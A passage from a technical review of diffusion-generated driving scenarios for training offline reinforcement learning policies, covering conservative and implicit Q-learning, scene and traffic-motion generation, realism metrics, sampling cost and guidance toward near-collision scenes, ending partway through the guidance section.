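# Diffusion-generated driving scenarios for training reinforcement learning policies

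## Driving logs, offline reinforcement learning and diffusion models

Diffusion-generated driving scenarios are short stretches of artificial traffic, usually 5 to 20 seconds long, with a road layout, road users and their motion. A diffusion model creates them by turning random noise into a sample step by step, after training on recordings of real driving, called driving logs. Researchers use the scenarios to train driving policies, which are functions that map what a car observes to what it does next. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by searching for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The generated traffic is meant to supply the dangerous situations that driving logs mostly lack.

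### How little of a log is dangerous

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) puts safety-critical interactions at under 0.03% of real-world driving time. It cites *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset paper from the robotaxi company Waymo that measured something slightly different. An automatic search of 6,391,012 miles of recent logs found 6,888 miles (0.1%) that matched the paper's criteria, and human reviewers kept 30% of the matches, leaving about 0.03%.

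The figure is therefore a share of miles, not time, and it covers "long-tail" scenes. These include roadworks, debris, animals and emergency vehicles, as well as cyclists who lose control and drivers who cut in. Many of these scenes need not involve a near collision, so the safety-critical share of the logs is probably smaller still. Waymo's web page for the related research challenge gives under 0.003% for the same dataset, a tenth of the paper's number, but the mileage arithmetic supports the paper.

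Safety-critical cases make up a larger share of driving logs when counted by encounters between road users instead of by miles, but there are still few of them. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) lists 18,299 possible interactions in nuScenes, a public set of urban logs that many driving studies use, and classes 2.1% of them as safety-critical. The nuScenes validation set has 41 safety-critical pairs.

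### Driving as a decision process

Reinforcement learning requires the driving task to be expressed as a Markov decision process. At each small time step, the car is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$, which depends only on $s$, $a$ and chance. The record $(s, a, r, s')$ is called a transition, and a driving log yields a long chain of them.

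*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses about 200,000 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, sampled ten times a second. The state includes the speed, acceleration and turning rate of the ego vehicle (the car that the policy drives); the position, velocity, size and type of the 15 nearest road users; nearby lane and crosswalk points; ten points along the intended route; and a few numbers about the goal, stop signs and traffic lights. The action is an acceleration between −10 and 8 m/s² and a steering angle of at most 0.8 radians either way. Such logs record the car's positions but not the driver's use of the pedals and wheel, so Guillen-Perez runs a simple vehicle model backwards to find the acceleration and steering that would have carried the car from each recorded position to the next.

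The reward comes from the researcher. A very simple one appears in a Waymo study by Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), *Imitation Is Not Enough*:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps its first argument between the other two. A car that passes 0.4 m from a parked van, 3 m inside the road edge, gets −0.6. A car that stands still on an empty road gets 0, which is the maximum. This is acceptable for Lu and colleagues because they also train the policy to imitate human drivers, which makes it move. A reward used without imitation needs more terms. *DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards speed up to a desired limit, penalises lateral offset, lateral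 acceleration and needless stopping, and subtracts 100 for a collision or for leaving the road.

The policy $\pi$ should maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Guillen-Perez sets it to 0.95 per tenth of a second, so a collision one second ahead counts about 60% as much as one now, and a collision five seconds ahead about 8% as much.

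Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy by letting it act and observing the results, which is dangerous on a public road. Offline reinforcement learning has the same objective, but the algorithm learns only from a fixed dataset of transitions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the standard tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe its core difficulty as one of "what if" questions. To do better than the recorded driver, the policy has to do something the driver did not do, and the data do not record what would have happened.

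### Why a copied driver drifts off the road

An alternative to learning from reward is to copy the human driver. Behavioural cloning does this by training a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. When the network drives, a small steering error can put the car 20 cm to the left of where the human would have been. Careful drivers are rarely in that state, so the log has few examples of how to recover from it. The next prediction is then a little worse, and the car moves further from anything in the data.

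Levine and colleagues quote a bound on the number of mistakes made by a policy that copies logged driving. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the log, the best possible guarantee over $H$ steps is $C + H^2\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. If an expert could also label the states that the policy reaches, the guarantee would improve to $C + H\epsilon$. For a nine-second scene of 90 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the $H^2\epsilon$ and $H\epsilon$ terms are 8.1 and 0.09. These are worst cases, but the quadratic term explains why a low prediction error is a poor guide to performance on a long drive.

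The general name for the problem is distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the trained policy meets.

An open-loop test cannot detect drift because it compares the policy's planned path with the recorded one and never executes the plan, so errors cannot accumulate. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive in simulation, where its actions change what happens next. The two tests can give conflicting results. Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on 50 artificial scenes in which another vehicle passes dangerously close. The planner's collision rate fell from 1.67% to 0.63% in an open-loop test, but its closed-loop collision rate went from 37.5% to 38.8%. Results also depend on which open-loop measure is used. Across 19 submissions to their challenge, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the usual measure, average distance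 from the recorded path, and scores based on human ratings of several possible paths.

In many closed-loop tests, including those of Lu and colleagues, the other road users replay their recorded movements and do not respond to the ego vehicle. Simulators with reactive agents remove this problem but need a believable model of how people react.

### Values for actions that nobody tried

Most offline methods start from Q-learning. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves well afterwards. The best possible Q-function satisfies

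$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

and the algorithm trains a network until both sides roughly agree on the recorded transitions. The weak point is the maximum. It ranges over every action the car could take in $s'$, including those that no recorded driver took anywhere near that state, and for those the network's output is a guess.

Suppose keeping the lane has a true value of 5 in some state, and a hard swerve into oncoming traffic has a true value of −50 but never occurs in the log. If the network happens to output 9 for the swerve, the maximum selects 9. This inflated value enters the training target for the preceding state and then spreads to earlier states. An underestimate of the swerve's value does not cause this problem, because the maximum ignores it. An online learner would swerve, crash and correct the estimate, but an offline learner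 can't correct it by trying the swerve.

In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) trained a policy that drives from camera images alone, using a training term that keeps it close to human driving. With the term at its chosen strength, the policy collided in 29.9% of safety-critical test runs, compared with 87.3% without the term.

### Two pessimistic methods

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the data do not cover. Conservative Q-learning, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, does this with an extra term in the training loss. In the simplified form that Guillen-Perez uses, the algorithm minimises

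$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right) + L_{\text{Bellman}}(Q)$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $L_{\text{Bellman}}$ is the ordinary Q-learning error and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The log-sum-exp expression is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down whichever actions currently look best. The next expression pushes the recorded actions back up. Take three possible actions with estimated values 1, 1 and 5, where the driver took one of those worth 1. The bracket comes to about 4.0. If the unrecorded 5 drops to 1, the bracket falls to about 1.1. An action keeps a high value only if the data support it, and Kumar and colleagues designed the method so that its estimates form a lower bound on the true values.

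When $\alpha$ is too high, the policy becomes too cautious, and researchers are still working on this problem. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps the conservative idea but computes values over several recorded steps at a time, which reduces the excess pessimism.

Implicit Q-learning, from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoids asking about unrecorded actions in the first place. It adds a function $V(s)$, the value of being in a state, and trains it on recorded actions only:

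$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))\right|\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary averaging. With $\tau = 0.7$, which *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives as the typical setting, actions better than $V$ weigh 0.7 and actions worse than $V$ weigh 0.3. If drivers in similar states took two actions, one worth 0 and one worth 10, the average is 5 but $V$ settles at 7. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The Q-function then learns from $r + \gamma V(s')$, with no maximum over actions, and the policy comes from a weighted form of cloning:

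$$L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

This copies good recorded actions strongly and poor ones weakly, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours the good ones.

Pessimism keeps the policy from overestimating actions that the data do not cover, but it also works against rare manoeuvres. If almost no driver in the log brakes to a stop from motorway speed or swerves round a fallen scooter, the data do not cover those actions either. Conservative Q-learning lowers their estimated values, and implicit Q-learning has almost no examples of them to copy. Levine and colleagues note that if a dataset contains no transitions into high-reward regions, it may be impossible to discover those regions, whatever the algorithm.

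### What offline learning achieves on driving data

Even so, offline reinforcement learning can beat imitation on ordinary logs. Guillen-Perez trained a behavioural clone and a conservative Q-learning policy on the same data with the same network design, then tested both in closed loop on 1,000 validation scenes. The Q-learning policy succeeded in 54.4% of scenes and collided in 4.1%, compared with 17.3% and 31.1% for the clone. Using larger and better-structured clones had raised success from 5.2% to 17.3%, but most of the gain came from changing the learning method.

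The policy reached its goal in only 53.2% of scenes, and it collided so rarely that much of the remaining failure must be lack of progress. The state includes ten points from the path the human driver went on to take. Both policies receive these points, so the comparison is fair, but they make the task easier. The test scenes are also new examples of the same kind of traffic, so the results are little evidence of how the policy would handle unfamiliar danger.

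Noguchi and Yamamoto tested policies in 20 reconstructed dangerous scenes, in which another vehicle cuts in, approaches head-on or blocks the lane. Their offline policy collided in 29.9% of runs, compared with 38.2% for the best imitation policy, and completed 52.8% of its route in normal driving, compared with 31.8%. These gains are over a low baseline, and the offline policy still collided in 51.1% of the normal scenes.

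Noguchi and Yamamoto made their training data by running imitation policies with added random noise in a simulator, rather than relying on logs alone. This produced crashes and recoveries as well as clean driving, and they then kept the dataset fixed. The mix of data strongly affected performance. When they replaced part of the data with the output of a policy that chose actions at random, the trained policy completed 72.0% of its route but collided in 74.7% of the dangerous scenes.

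Lu and colleagues found something similar about difficult examples. They trained in a closed-loop simulation on more than 100,000 miles of driving, so their method is not offline. Combining imitation with reward cut failures on the hardest scenes by over 38% compared with imitation alone. When they trained on only the hardest 1% of scenes, pure imitation did clearly worse than it had with all the data, while the combined method largely kept its performance. Hard scenes seem to require a training signal that marks failures, which imitation alone does not provide.

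### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel gave the formulation that most later work follows in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Let $x_0$ be one training example. For traffic it could be the recorded positions of 20 vehicles at 90 moments, which makes 3,600 numbers. The noisy version at level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

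where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a preset schedule and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ runs from 1 to the last level $T$. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, for instance, $x_t$ is half the original plus 0.87 times the noise. At level $T$ practically nothing of the original remains.

Training repeats one exercise many times. The algorithm picks an example, a level and some noise, mixes them by the formula, and has a network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict the noise from the mixture:

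$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\right]$$

To generate a new scene, the sampler starts at level $T$ with pure noise. At each level, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler removes a small part of it, usually adds a little fresh noise, and moves down one level. After the last step, the 3,600 numbers describe a traffic scene. Different starting noise gives a different scene.

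A diffusion model learns to approximate the distribution of its training data, so the driving scenarios it generates tend to look like real traffic, but dangerous situations also tend to be about as rare in them as in real traffic. Researchers can make these situations more common by changing the denoising steps to favour, say, near collisions, a technique known as guidance.

### The model as driver and the model as data source

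Driving research uses diffusion models in two separate roles. One is as the driving policy itself, as in DiDrive. There $x_0$ is an action, and the network denoises it while taking the current state as an additional input. A diffusion model can represent several distinct good choices, such as yielding or overtaking, where a simpler policy might average them into an action no driver would take. At each decision, DiDrive draws 32 candidate actions and takes the one with the highest average score from several value networks. To stay close to the data, it gives more weight to the better recorded actions instead of searching among unrecorded ones.

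Guo and colleagues trained it offline on 1.1 million time steps from one town in CARLA, an open driving simulator, where 80% of the data came from expert policies and 20% from random exploration. They then tested it over 100 episodes per setting, including in a town that was not in the training data. These are some of their results there, with 60 other vehicles on the map:

| Method | Episodes without a crash or road departure | Average distance |
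|---|---|---|
| DiDrive | 81% | 283 m |
| Conservative Q-learning | 70% | 145 m |
| Diffusion-QL (another diffusion policy) | 66% | 199 m |
| Implicit Q-learning | 58% | 264 m |
| QGPO (another diffusion policy) | 49% | 58 m |

The distance column matters because a car that hardly moves rarely crashes. With 20 other vehicles, QGPO was counted as successful in 72% of episodes but covered only 55 m on average. Conservative Q-learning was overly cautious, as expected. The comparison includes no pure imitation policy. DiDrive generates no new traffic and learns only from transitions in the original dataset.

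In the other role, which is the subject of this report, the diffusion model generates training material instead of controlling the car. It runs before or during training, and the policy being trained may be of any type. The sample $x_0$ can be a road layout with moving traffic, a set of camera images, or a synthetic transition, which is a generated record of state, action, reward and next state that the learner uses like a recorded one. Related systems called world models predict what the car will observe next, given its own action. When a diffusion policy produces a bad sample, the result is a bad manoeuvre at that moment, which a test drive can expose. Errors from a data generator instead enter the training set. If it generates a car that passes through a barrier without a collision, the policy learns from that event as if it were real, and the pessimistic methods above will treat it as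 covered by data.

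## Generating road layouts and traffic movement

Many driving policies take numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. The one Guillen-Perez trained, for example, takes lane points, positions and speeds. To make a scenario for such a policy, a diffusion model only has to generate the road layout, the road users and their motion, all of which it can output as lists of numbers.

### Lanes as lines, road users as boxes

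*Scenario Dreamer* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2025) represents a scene as a 64 m by 64 m square seen from above, centred on the ego vehicle and facing its direction of travel. Each lane is a centreline of 20 two-dimensional points. Each road user is a box described by eight numbers: two for position, one for speed, two for heading (its cosine and sine), and one each for length, width and type. A separate table records, for every pair of lanes, whether one leads into the other or runs alongside it. This table gives a simulated car the list of lanes it could drive into next.

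Earlier generators drew each scene as an image in which most pixels were empty. At 25 cm per pixel, a 64 m square has 65,536 pixels. Rowe and colleagues represent a scene from the Waymo data with at most 4,240 numbers, plus a table of links.

Motion adds a time axis, and models commonly record it as either positions or controls. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, stores positions in an array with one row per road user and one column per tenth of a second. Each cell holds position, heading, size, type and a flag for whether the road user is present. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) stores two controls per time step, acceleration and turning rate. An eight-second plan at ten steps a second has 160 numbers per vehicle, which principal component analysis, a standard statistical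 compression method, reduces to 32.

| Content | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes, Rowe and colleagues | 100 lanes × 20 points × 2 | 4,000 |
| Road users at the start, Rowe and colleagues | 30 × 8 | 240 |
| Motion as positions, Tan and colleagues | 128 road users × 91 steps × 12 | 139,776 |
| Motion as compressed controls, Phoolari and colleagues | 64 road users × 32 | 2,048 |

When a diffusion model generates controls, a simple vehicle model converts them into positions, so a generated car cannot slide sideways. It could still turn on the spot, because the controls set the turning rate separately from the speed. The vehicle model also doesn't suit pedestrians, who do not move like cars. Generating positions directly works for every kind of road user but does not rule out impossible movements.

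### Scenario Dreamer: the scene first, then the movement

Scenario Dreamer uses diffusion only for the starting scene, and a different kind of network then moves the traffic.

An autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses data and the other restores it, first turns each lane into a code of 24 numbers and each road user into a code of 8. The diffusion model learns to generate these codes through the noise-prediction training described earlier. To make a new scene, the sampler chooses how many lanes and road users to include, based on how often those counts occur in the training data, and fills that many codes with random noise. A user can also set the two counts directly to get a denser or emptier scene. The network then removes the noise from all the codes together over 100 steps. At each step, it updates every code using information from the other lanes and road users, so that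 cars end up on lanes and lanes join up.

Lanes have no natural order, unlike the pixels in an image, so under heavy noise the network cannot determine which real lane a given code should turn into. Rowe and colleagues therefore sort the lanes, mainly by their lowest coordinate along the direction of travel, and attach each lane's rank to its code. Without this ordering, the distance between generated and real lane layouts rose from 1.05 to 1.36 (lower is better).

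The square is small, so to build a longer route the sampler moves the square to the end of the planned path, keeps the half that already exists and generates the other half to match. Repeating this can produce a 500 m route. The smaller version of the model generates a scene in 0.09 seconds and took 96 GPU hours to train, compared with 0.67 seconds and 960 GPU hours for the larger version of SLEDGE, an image-based generator.

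CtRL-Sim, a transformer with about 8 million parameters trained on the Waymo logs, then moves the traffic. At each time step it chooses one of 384 small movements for every road user, such as a slight shift forward with a slight turn. It also predicts a score for the next two seconds, which is lower if the road user comes close to the ego vehicle or hits it. Sampling high scores produces cautious traffic, while sampling low scores produces traffic that tends to collide with the ego vehicle. The next section covers this second use along with other steering methods.

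### Measuring realism

A newly generated scene has no recording to match, so researchers compare large collections. Rowe and colleagues took 50,000 generated scenes and 50,000 real ones and compared the histograms of properties such as speed, distance to the nearest vehicle and offset from the lane centre. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two histograms $p$ and $q$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

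KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of $p\log(p/m)$ over the bins, where $m$ is the average of the real and generated histograms. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two histograms' KL divergences from $m$, and it is 0 when the histograms are identical. If half of the real cars are within 10 m of their nearest neighbour but 90% of the generated cars are, the Jensen–Shannon divergence over those two bins is about 0.10, using natural logarithms.

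To compare generated motion with real motion, many studies use the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the values of one distribution would have to shift to turn it into the other. If every generated car accelerated 0.5 m/s² harder than its real counterpart, the distance in its plain form would be 0.5. Studies usually average the distance over forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

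Generated scenes can match real data in their overall statistics even when some individual scenes are unrealistic. On nuPlan, another public set of driving logs, Scenario Dreamer matched real vehicle spacing much more closely than SLEDGE did, but the collision rate among its starting boxes was still 9.3%, compared with 21.2% for SLEDGE. On the Waymo data, Scenario Dreamer's rate was 4.8%. A filter can easily remove such scenes by checking for overlapping boxes. Collisions that develop later are harder to deal with, since a training scenario may contain a crash on purpose.

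This is why studies also report how often the simulated road users collide or leave the road. Phoolari and colleagues count the share of all road users that collide at any point, and report 4.8%. In *Controllable Latent Diffusion for Traffic Simulation*, Xiao, Erden and Wang (2025) instead count the share of scenarios in which the ego vehicle collides (22.6%) or leaves the road (13.6%). The two studies' results can't be compared directly because they use different definitions and datasets.

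### Reinforcement learning agents in generated scenes

Rowe and colleagues also tested their scenes with driving policies. They used PPO, a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents for 100 million steps on 100 recorded Waymo scenes, then ran the agents in 250 test scenes of each type, with five repetitions.

| Other road users | Test scenes | Route | Collided | Finished the route |
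|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | Real | 55 m | 29.3% | 63.8% |
| CtRL-Sim | Real | 55 m | 35.7% | 59.4% |
| CtRL-Sim | Generated | 55 m | 33.8% | 59.8% |
| CtRL-Sim | Generated | 100 m | 52.8% | 38.2% |
| CtRL-Sim, collision-seeking | Generated | 100 m | 59.0% | 32.1% |

With the same traffic model and route length, the agents did almost equally well on generated and real roads. This is better evidence of realism than a histogram comparison, because a policy responds to lanes, spacing and speeds together.

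Longer scenes seem to be no harder per metre than shorter ones, although Rowe and colleagues take the results on long routes as a sign that longer scenes challenge the agents more. The agents finished 59.8% of 55 m routes and 38.2% of 100 m routes. If the risk of failure per metre were constant, the first figure would imply a success rate of $0.598^{100/55}$, or about 39%, at 100 m. Only the collision-seeking traffic made driving more dangerous per metre.

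The agents also drove poorly. They crashed often even in recorded scenes, perhaps partly because their reward was 1 for reaching the end of the route, with a collision weighted at only 0.1. Since they trained only on recorded scenes, the experiment shows how generated scenes work for testing policies, but gives no evidence that training on generated scenes helps.

### From one car at a time to the whole scene

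Researchers have used diffusion to generate traffic movement since *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) introduced CTG, a model trained on the 5.5 hours of vehicle paths in nuScenes. CTG generates one vehicle's controls from a map of its surroundings and the recent paths of its neighbours. At each of its 100 denoising steps, a vehicle model converts the noisy controls into positions, and the network uses both to predict the clean path rather than the noise.

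In one test setting, removing the vehicle model raised CTG's realism deviation, the averaged Wasserstein distance described above, from 0.36 to more than 3.3. The share of vehicles that crashed or left the road rose from 16% to more than 60%.

In closed-loop tests on 100 scenes of 20 seconds each, plain samples from CTG had a realism deviation of 0.40, compared with 0.90 to 1.36 for competing simulators before any extra optimisation. But smooth, human-looking acceleration evidently does not keep cars apart, since 30% of CTG's vehicles crashed or left the road, compared with about 25% for BITS, one of the competing simulators.

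CTG samples each vehicle separately, which probably causes some of the conflicts between vehicles. When two cars approach a crossing where either could go first, each car's distribution reasonably includes both "go" and "wait", so separate draws will sometimes give "go" to both. Zhong and colleagues reduced such conflicts by guiding sampling with a collision rule. *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (2023), a follow-up by an overlapping group, changed the model instead. Its system, CTG++, denoises the paths of all vehicles together, using a transformer that relates the vehicles to each other and each moment to the next.

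### A lane merge, from noise to finished paths

An invented example of a slow merge shows how the parts fit together. Its steps follow Scenario Dreamer for the layout and the model by Phoolari and colleagues for the motion.

Suppose the sampler draws three lanes and three road users, represented by 3 × 24 + 3 × 8 = 96 numbers that are all random noise at first. After 100 denoising steps, the decoder turns these numbers into three lines of 20 points for the lanes and three boxes for the road users. The lanes are a main road, a ramp, and the road beyond the point where they merge. In the table of links, both the main road and the ramp lead into the road beyond. The ego vehicle is already 10 m past the merge point. Cars A and B are each 15 m before it, A on the main road and B on the ramp. All three vehicles drive at 8 m/s, so A and B would both reach the merge point after about 1.9 seconds.

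Next comes the movement of A and B. The ego vehicle has its own policy, and the generator does not control it. An ordinary motion predictor proposes several futures for each car, such as keeping its speed, slowing down or speeding up. The most likely future for each car on its own is to keep its speed, and combining those two futures produces a crash. The proposals are useful as a starting point, though. The system converts them into compressed controls and calculates their mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ for each car. Sampling then starts from

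$$\tilde y_S = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_S}\;\mu + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_S}\;\sigma\,\epsilon$$

where $S$ is the noisiest level and $\epsilon$ is standard random noise. With the noise schedule that Phoolari and colleagues use, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_S}$ is about 0.28. So the noisiest training examples still contain more than a quarter of the original signal, and a sampler that began from pure noise would begin somewhere the network had rarely been during training.

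The network then denoises the 64 numbers for A and B together, in as few as five steps. Because each car's update depends on the current estimate for the other, the two plans can become compatible. The vehicle model turns the controls into paths. In one outcome, A accelerates at 1 m/s² while B brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds. B reaches the merge point after 2.75 seconds, when A is about 11 m past it. Different starting noise might produce a scene where B goes first and A drops back.

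The simulator carries out only the first tenth of a second of these paths, then generates new ones from the updated positions. If the ego vehicle suddenly brakes for a pedestrian, A's next plan can therefore include braking too.

Phoolari and colleagues tested the system on 500 Waymo scenes. Without guidance, 4.8% of road users collided and 3.3% left the road. When they replaced joint denoising with picking one proposal per car, with a penalty for overlaps, 7.3% collided and 6.1% left the road. With a rule-based model that follows the lane and keeps its distance, the rates were 11.7% and 9.1%. The picked proposals were slightly closer to the recorded paths (1.62 m off on average in the best attempt, compared with 1.68 m), so joint denoising made the cars' paths fit together better but did not predict each path more accurately.

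### Minutes of traffic instead of seconds

A fixed set of road users can be enough for eight or nine seconds of traffic, but over a minute some arrive, some leave, and some are temporarily hidden, such as a cyclist behind a bus. SceneDiffuser++ handles these changes with the presence flag in its array. The flag switches on partway through a row when a road user appears and off when one leaves or is hidden. A second array holds the traffic lights, and the model denoises both arrays together.

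When the flag marks a road user as absent, the other numbers in that cell are meaningless. During training, Tan and colleagues set those numbers to zero and train the model only on the flag at such moments. During sampling, they multiply each provisional value by the predicted flag, so a flag of 0.3 shrinks a road user's values to 30%. Removing this multiplication raised the divergence between simulated and real collision rates from 0.42 to 0.67.

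SceneDiffuser++ was trained on 9.1-second Waymo clips, but it generates minutes of traffic on maps extending a kilometre around the recorded route, using its own output as the history for what comes next. Over 60 seconds, with a rule-based planner driving the ego vehicle, its average divergence from real traffic was 0.29, compared with 0.48 for both the rule-based traffic model and the older SceneDiffuser. SceneDiffuser has the same road users throughout and had to keep them all near the ego vehicle. Over a long run, its traffic came to a standstill.

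The weak point of SceneDiffuser++ is collisions. With the same planner, its collision divergence was 0.44, worse than the 0.38 and 0.37 of the two alternatives. Tan and colleagues explain that the model adds cars without access to the planner's next moves, so a new car can appear directly in the ego vehicle's path.

Some of that gap may come from how the simulations are scored. Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026) point out in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* that if a traffic model never adds cars, the road gradually empties, which leaves less to collide with and makes its score misleadingly good. They also criticise the practice, which Tan and colleagues follow, of comparing long simulations with the histogram of an entire dataset. Slow city driving dominates such a histogram, so a realistic motorway scene will score badly. In their test on 63 simulator variants,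 the speed and acceleration part of the whole-dataset score correlated negatively with Waymo's standard measure, which compares each road user with its own recording. Comparing each simulated stretch only with the most similar recorded scenes raised the overall correlation from 0.74 to 0.83.

### One long plan or many short ones

Models of this kind usually plan motion further ahead than they execute it. *DRIFT* (Yu, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) generates motion over a planning window and plans again after a shorter execution window. If the two windows are equal, the scenario is a single finished path per car. This takes little compute and keeps the motion consistent, and it suits a dataset in which the ego vehicle moves exactly as the generator predicted. But when a learning policy drives the ego vehicle, the other cars keep to their paths even if that means hitting it.

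Frequent replanning makes the traffic react, but Tan and colleagues found that it also makes the number of road users less realistic. When the model replanned every second instead of every eight, the collision divergence fell from 0.45 to 0.31, while the divergence in the number of road users present rose from 0.28 to 0.35. With a short execution window, the only new road users that appear are those the model placed in the first moments of a plan, so the traffic thins out or thickens at the wrong times.

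Long execution windows also let small errors grow. *RiskFlow* (2026), a study of near-collision scenarios, tested windows of one to five seconds and found more drift, off-road driving and abnormal motion in the longer ones. Its realism score fell from 0.74 at one second to 0.54 at five. *ForSim* (2026) compared ways of moving the surrounding traffic while a policy trains, and found that rolling out a single prediction worked well over a short horizon but often ended with cars off the road.

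Replanning does not remove drift either, because each plan starts from the model's own previous output. A cloned driver has the same problem. When Tan and colleagues extended their runs from 30 seconds to 300, replanning every four seconds, the divergence rose from 0.25 to 0.40 for the number of road users and from 0.12 to 0.21 for driving off the road. The collision divergence stayed at about 0.41 throughout, so the model's collision errors do not seem to build up over time.

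Merges in generated traffic are particularly hard to check. A common safety measure is time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. An 8 m gap and a closing speed of 2 m/s give 4 seconds. The measure applies to cars in the same lane, so car B on the ramp has no time to collision until it joins the main road. Yu and colleagues therefore mark pairs of lanes that cross or merge as conflicts and check them separately.

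### The cost of sampling

Each denoising step runs the whole network once, and a simulator that replans every tenth of a second has to repeat all the steps for each plan. Phoolari and colleagues report an average of 91 milliseconds per plan with five steps and 411 with 25. An eight-second scene needs 80 plans, which take about 7 seconds to compute with five steps and 33 with 25.

More denoising steps did not consistently improve the traffic. When sampling started from the proposals, the collision rate rose from 4.8% at five steps to 5.6% at 25. When it started from plain noise, the rate fell slightly, from 5.2% to 5.0%. Most of the benefit thus comes from the warm start, and the five-step setting was the fastest and the best. Adding collision and road-edge guidance lowered the collision rate to 4.0% but took 129 milliseconds per plan and made the acceleration profile less realistic.

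Rowe and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents for 100 million steps, which took about a day on one GPU with a fast simulator. If every step had to wait for a 91-millisecond plan, and the plans were generated one at a time, the same training would take about 105 days. Running many scenes in parallel would shorten this, but the gap is large. This is a strong reason to generate scenarios in advance, or to use diffusion once per scene and a faster method for the movement, as Scenario Dreamer does.

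Diffusion also has strong competition for the movement stage. Recent leading traffic models treat driving like text, predicting each road user's next small movement from a fixed vocabulary, as CtRL-Sim does. RosettaSim, which Xiao and colleagues built on a small language model, scored 0.7833 on Waymo's eight-second realism benchmark. The best model in their comparison, CAT-K, scored 0.7846 with the same next-movement approach. Diffusion samples more slowly, but it lets a user change the objective at generation time without retraining.

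## Steering the generator towards rare and dangerous events

To make hazards more common through guidance, the user defines a function $J$ that is low for the wanted scenes, and the sampler pushes its denoising steps towards lower $J$. For near collisions, $J$ can simply be the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another car.

### One guided denoising step

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density that the model has learned for a scene $x$. Guidance aims at samples from a changed density:

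$$p_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-\lambda J(x)}$$

The user sets the strength $\lambda$, and $\lambda = 0$ leaves the model unchanged. As $\lambda$ grows, low-cost scenes gain weight, but a scene still needs a reasonable $p(x)$ to appear often. The $p(x)$ factor should keep a generated near collision looking like traffic.

A diffusion sampler does not need the density itself, only the direction in which its logarithm rises fastest:

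$$\nabla \log p_\lambda(x) = \nabla \log p(x) - \lambda\,\nabla J(x)$$

The trained network already supplies the first term, because the noise it predicts points away from likely scenes. The second term is the derivative of a formula that the user wrote. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, spell out the resulting step for E2E-CDiff, a system that steers cars in CARLA. With $\lambda$ written out, it is

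$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_\theta(x_t) - \sigma_t^2\,\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} J(\hat x_0),\ \sigma_t^2 I\right)$$

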